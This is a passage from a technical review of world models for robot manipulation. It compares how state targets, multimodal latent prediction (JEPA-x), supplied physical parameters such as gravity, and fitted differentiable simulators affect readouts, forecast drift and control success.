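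Extra training can produce some of the same improvement as a state target. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) reports a control in which released LeWM checkpoints were trained for five more epochs, either with a state target or with the original loss alone, and the two versions were indistinguishable. Adding the target almost guarantees that the state is easier to read out, as in the two-ball world. *PhyLatent* uses LeWM's released checkpoints as its baseline without matching the training budgets, so the state target may not account for all of its gain.

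### Better readouts without better forecasts

Wen and colleagues tested directly whether a more readable state leads to better forecasts. They trained one model on 22 combinations of object and task, such as stacking blocks and tossing a tennis ball. To judge the latent states separately from the predictor trained with them, they froze each encoder and trained a new predictor. The new predictor's drift is its rollout error relative to assuming that nothing changes, so lower is better.

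| Training | Object position (R²) | Drift | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.978 | 0.361 | 53.6% |
| LeWM with state target | 0.991 | 0.373 | 53.7% |
| JEPA-x | 0.978 | 0.104 | 78.2% |

The state target made the object's position easier to read but didn't change forecasts or control. JEPA-x had the opposite effect. Using the extra output to predict the next physical state instead of the current one didn't help either, with success at 51 to 54 percent.

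JEPA-x uses the physical state differently. A second encoder turns it into a latent state of its own, and the predictor g has to forecast both kinds of latent state from a history of either kind:

L = Σ ‖g(Zᵐ, a) − zⁿ‖² + regularisation

Here m and n each stand for images or physical state, Zᵐ is the recent history in form m, a is the action, and zⁿ is the next latent state in form n. The sum has four terms, one for each combination of m and n. The image encoder must therefore produce latent states that change under an action in the same way as the physical ones. After training, only the image encoder and the predictor remain.

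When Wen and colleagues paired each video with the physical record of a different episode, success fell to 3.6 percent, so the benefit depends on correct pairs. Just aligning the two latent states frame by frame raised success to 72.6 percent, with a drift of 0.158. Much of the gain in control therefore doesn't require predicting from one form of data to the other.

The result with 22 configurations doesn't always hold. When Wen and colleagues trained on Cube alone, the plain state target lowered drift from 0.507 to 0.393. This agrees with Yan and colleagues, whose targets reduced the latent prediction error on Cube by 67 percent over the longest rollouts. That figure calls for some caution because each model's error is again measured in its own latent space, which may simply be easier to predict when it contains more information about the robot's joints. Better forecasts also don't guarantee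 better control. On Push-T, JEPA-x cut drift from 0.399 to 0.258, but its success rate stayed at about 94 to 95 percent.

PokeWorld's results already showed a gap between readouts and forecasts for hidden properties. The JEPA-x study found the same gap even for an object's position. Adding mass to the physical record would be an obvious next step, but the image encoder could match that record only where the images reveal the mass.

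### Giving the model the true value

Researchers can also give a model the physical parameter directly. *Semigroup-JEPA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds gravity to LeWM's action input as one more number. It also replaces the transformer predictor with a recurrent one and trains it on rollouts of five steps instead of one. The data are simulations of shapes that fall and bounce in a box. Gravity clustered around 4 m/s² in training, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and ranged from −2 to 10 m/s² in testing.

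To check whether the predictor uses the value of gravity it is given, Liu and colleagues supplied wrong values while keeping the recorded motion the same. The rollout error was lowest with the right value and generally grew as the supplied value moved away from it, which is good evidence that the predictor uses it. The new model's position error on a thrown ball was also about a third lower than DINO-WM's. That comparison is less informative because the two models also differ in their encoders, predictors and training.

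Supplying the value doesn't ensure correct forecasts outside the training range. In a simplified linear model, Liu and colleagues proved a bound on the error of a single step in free flight. It grows with gravity g in proportion to

√(1 + (g − μ_tr)²/σ_tr²)

where μ_tr and σ_tr are the mean and standard deviation of gravity in the training data. With a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the factor is 2.2 at g = 5 and 12 at g = 10. Doubling the spread of the training data would nearly halve the factor at g = 10. A model that knows the right number still has to learn from varied examples what the number does.

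The robot experiments provide less evidence about supplied parameters. A policy that used the new model's features caught a ball in 23.3 percent of trials, compared with 9.5 percent for one that used DINO-WM's. Both policies received the true gravity, so the difference must come from the features. The paper's introduction attributes the better features to the predictor, but its main experiment suggests they come from the encoder. When the researchers froze two encoders and trained the same two new predictors on each, rollout error was about 12 percent lower with the recurrent model's encoder, whichever predictor was used.

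Gravity is also an easy parameter to supply, because it is the same for every object in the scene and an engineer can look it up. The mass of an unfamiliar box is harder to supply, because a robot would have to estimate it first, for example from a test push.

### Fitting a simulator

PIN-WM makes this estimate with a simulator and does without a latent state. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PIN-WM*, assume that the object's shape is known and fit its mass, moment of inertia, restitution and friction. The robot first moves a camera around the object to learn what it looks like from every side, then pushes it a few times at random. A simulator computes how the object should move, and a renderer turns the computed motion into images:

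Iₜ₊₁ = render(simulate(xₜ, aₜ, θ), α)

Here xₜ contains the positions, orientations and velocities in the scene, aₜ is the push, θ contains the physical parameters, and α describes the object's appearance. Both steps are differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change in friction would alter every pixel. It adjusts θ until the rendered images match the real ones.

In such a model, mass is readable because it is an explicit number, and it affects the forecasts because it appears in the equations of motion. But it still isn't recoverable with a pusher like the one in *IMPULSE*, because the video doesn't depend on the mass and the fitted value is therefore arbitrary.

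Li and colleagues allow for errors in the fitted values by training a control policy in many copies of the simulator, each with slightly different physics and appearance. Without further training on the real robot, the policy pushed an object to a target in 75 percent of trials and flipped one over in 65 percent. These rates show that the whole procedure works, but not that the fitted friction is accurate, because a policy trained on varied physics can succeed even if that value is somewhat wrong.

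### The right equations or enough variety

Fitted parameters are easy to inspect and carry over to new tasks. An engineer can compare a fitted friction coefficient with a measurement and use it to plan a push of any strength, but only if the simulator has the right equations. Suppose a real puck slows through drag proportional to its speed, with γ = 2 per second, and the simulator contains only sliding friction. A puck that starts at 1 m/s travels 50 cm, which the simulator reproduces with a friction coefficient of 0.10. At half the speed, the real puck travels 25 cm and the simulated one 12.5 cm. At twice the speed, the real puck travels 1 m and the simulated one 2 m. More data would reveal the mismatch, but no single friction coefficient could match all three distances.

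*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, likewise judges that physics-based models in general extrapolate well when their assumptions hold, but that contact is discontinuous, friction is hard to estimate, and real materials and motors deviate from the ideal. The survey recommends using physics to constrain learned models rather than replace them.

*PhysCoRe* (Yin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) combines estimated material properties with a learned correction to simulate ropes, towels, soft toys and modelling clay. Its simulator divides an object into particles. From a short stretch of observed motion, one network estimates each particle's stiffness and its Poisson's ratio, which describes how much a material narrows when stretched. A second network corrects the simulator's velocities, up to a fixed limit, to make up for what the equations leave out.

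Measuring the stiffness of every part of a towel is impractical, so Yin and colleagues trained their estimator on simulated objects, whose stiffness is known. They took the hand movements from 14 real recordings and simulated them on 1,120 objects with randomly varied materials. On 12 real recordings, the method inferred the material from the first half and predicted the second half more accurately than the earlier methods it was compared with. This supports the forecasts more than the stiffness estimates, because the correction network was trained on real motion and could partly compensate for a wrong stiffness, and the real objects had no measured values to check against.

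Learned summaries need training data in which the physics varies, but they don't need equations for every material. In an early version of *IMPULSE* with only 64 training blocks, supplying the true physical parameters reduced the error in predicted position by about 21 percent but left the feature error unchanged. With 2,048 blocks, the same kind of test lowered the feature error too, though the early version also used different inputs, so the amount of data may not be the only reason. PhysiCalWorld's descriptor trained on 135 physical settings per environment. The few-shot adapters for the weighted box needed only three attempts, but what they learned applied to one deployment.

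With 2,048 blocks, the raw push measurements worked as well as the summary based on contact equations. The equations might have an advantage with few training objects, because the network would not have to learn how to infer ρ and e from spin and speed.
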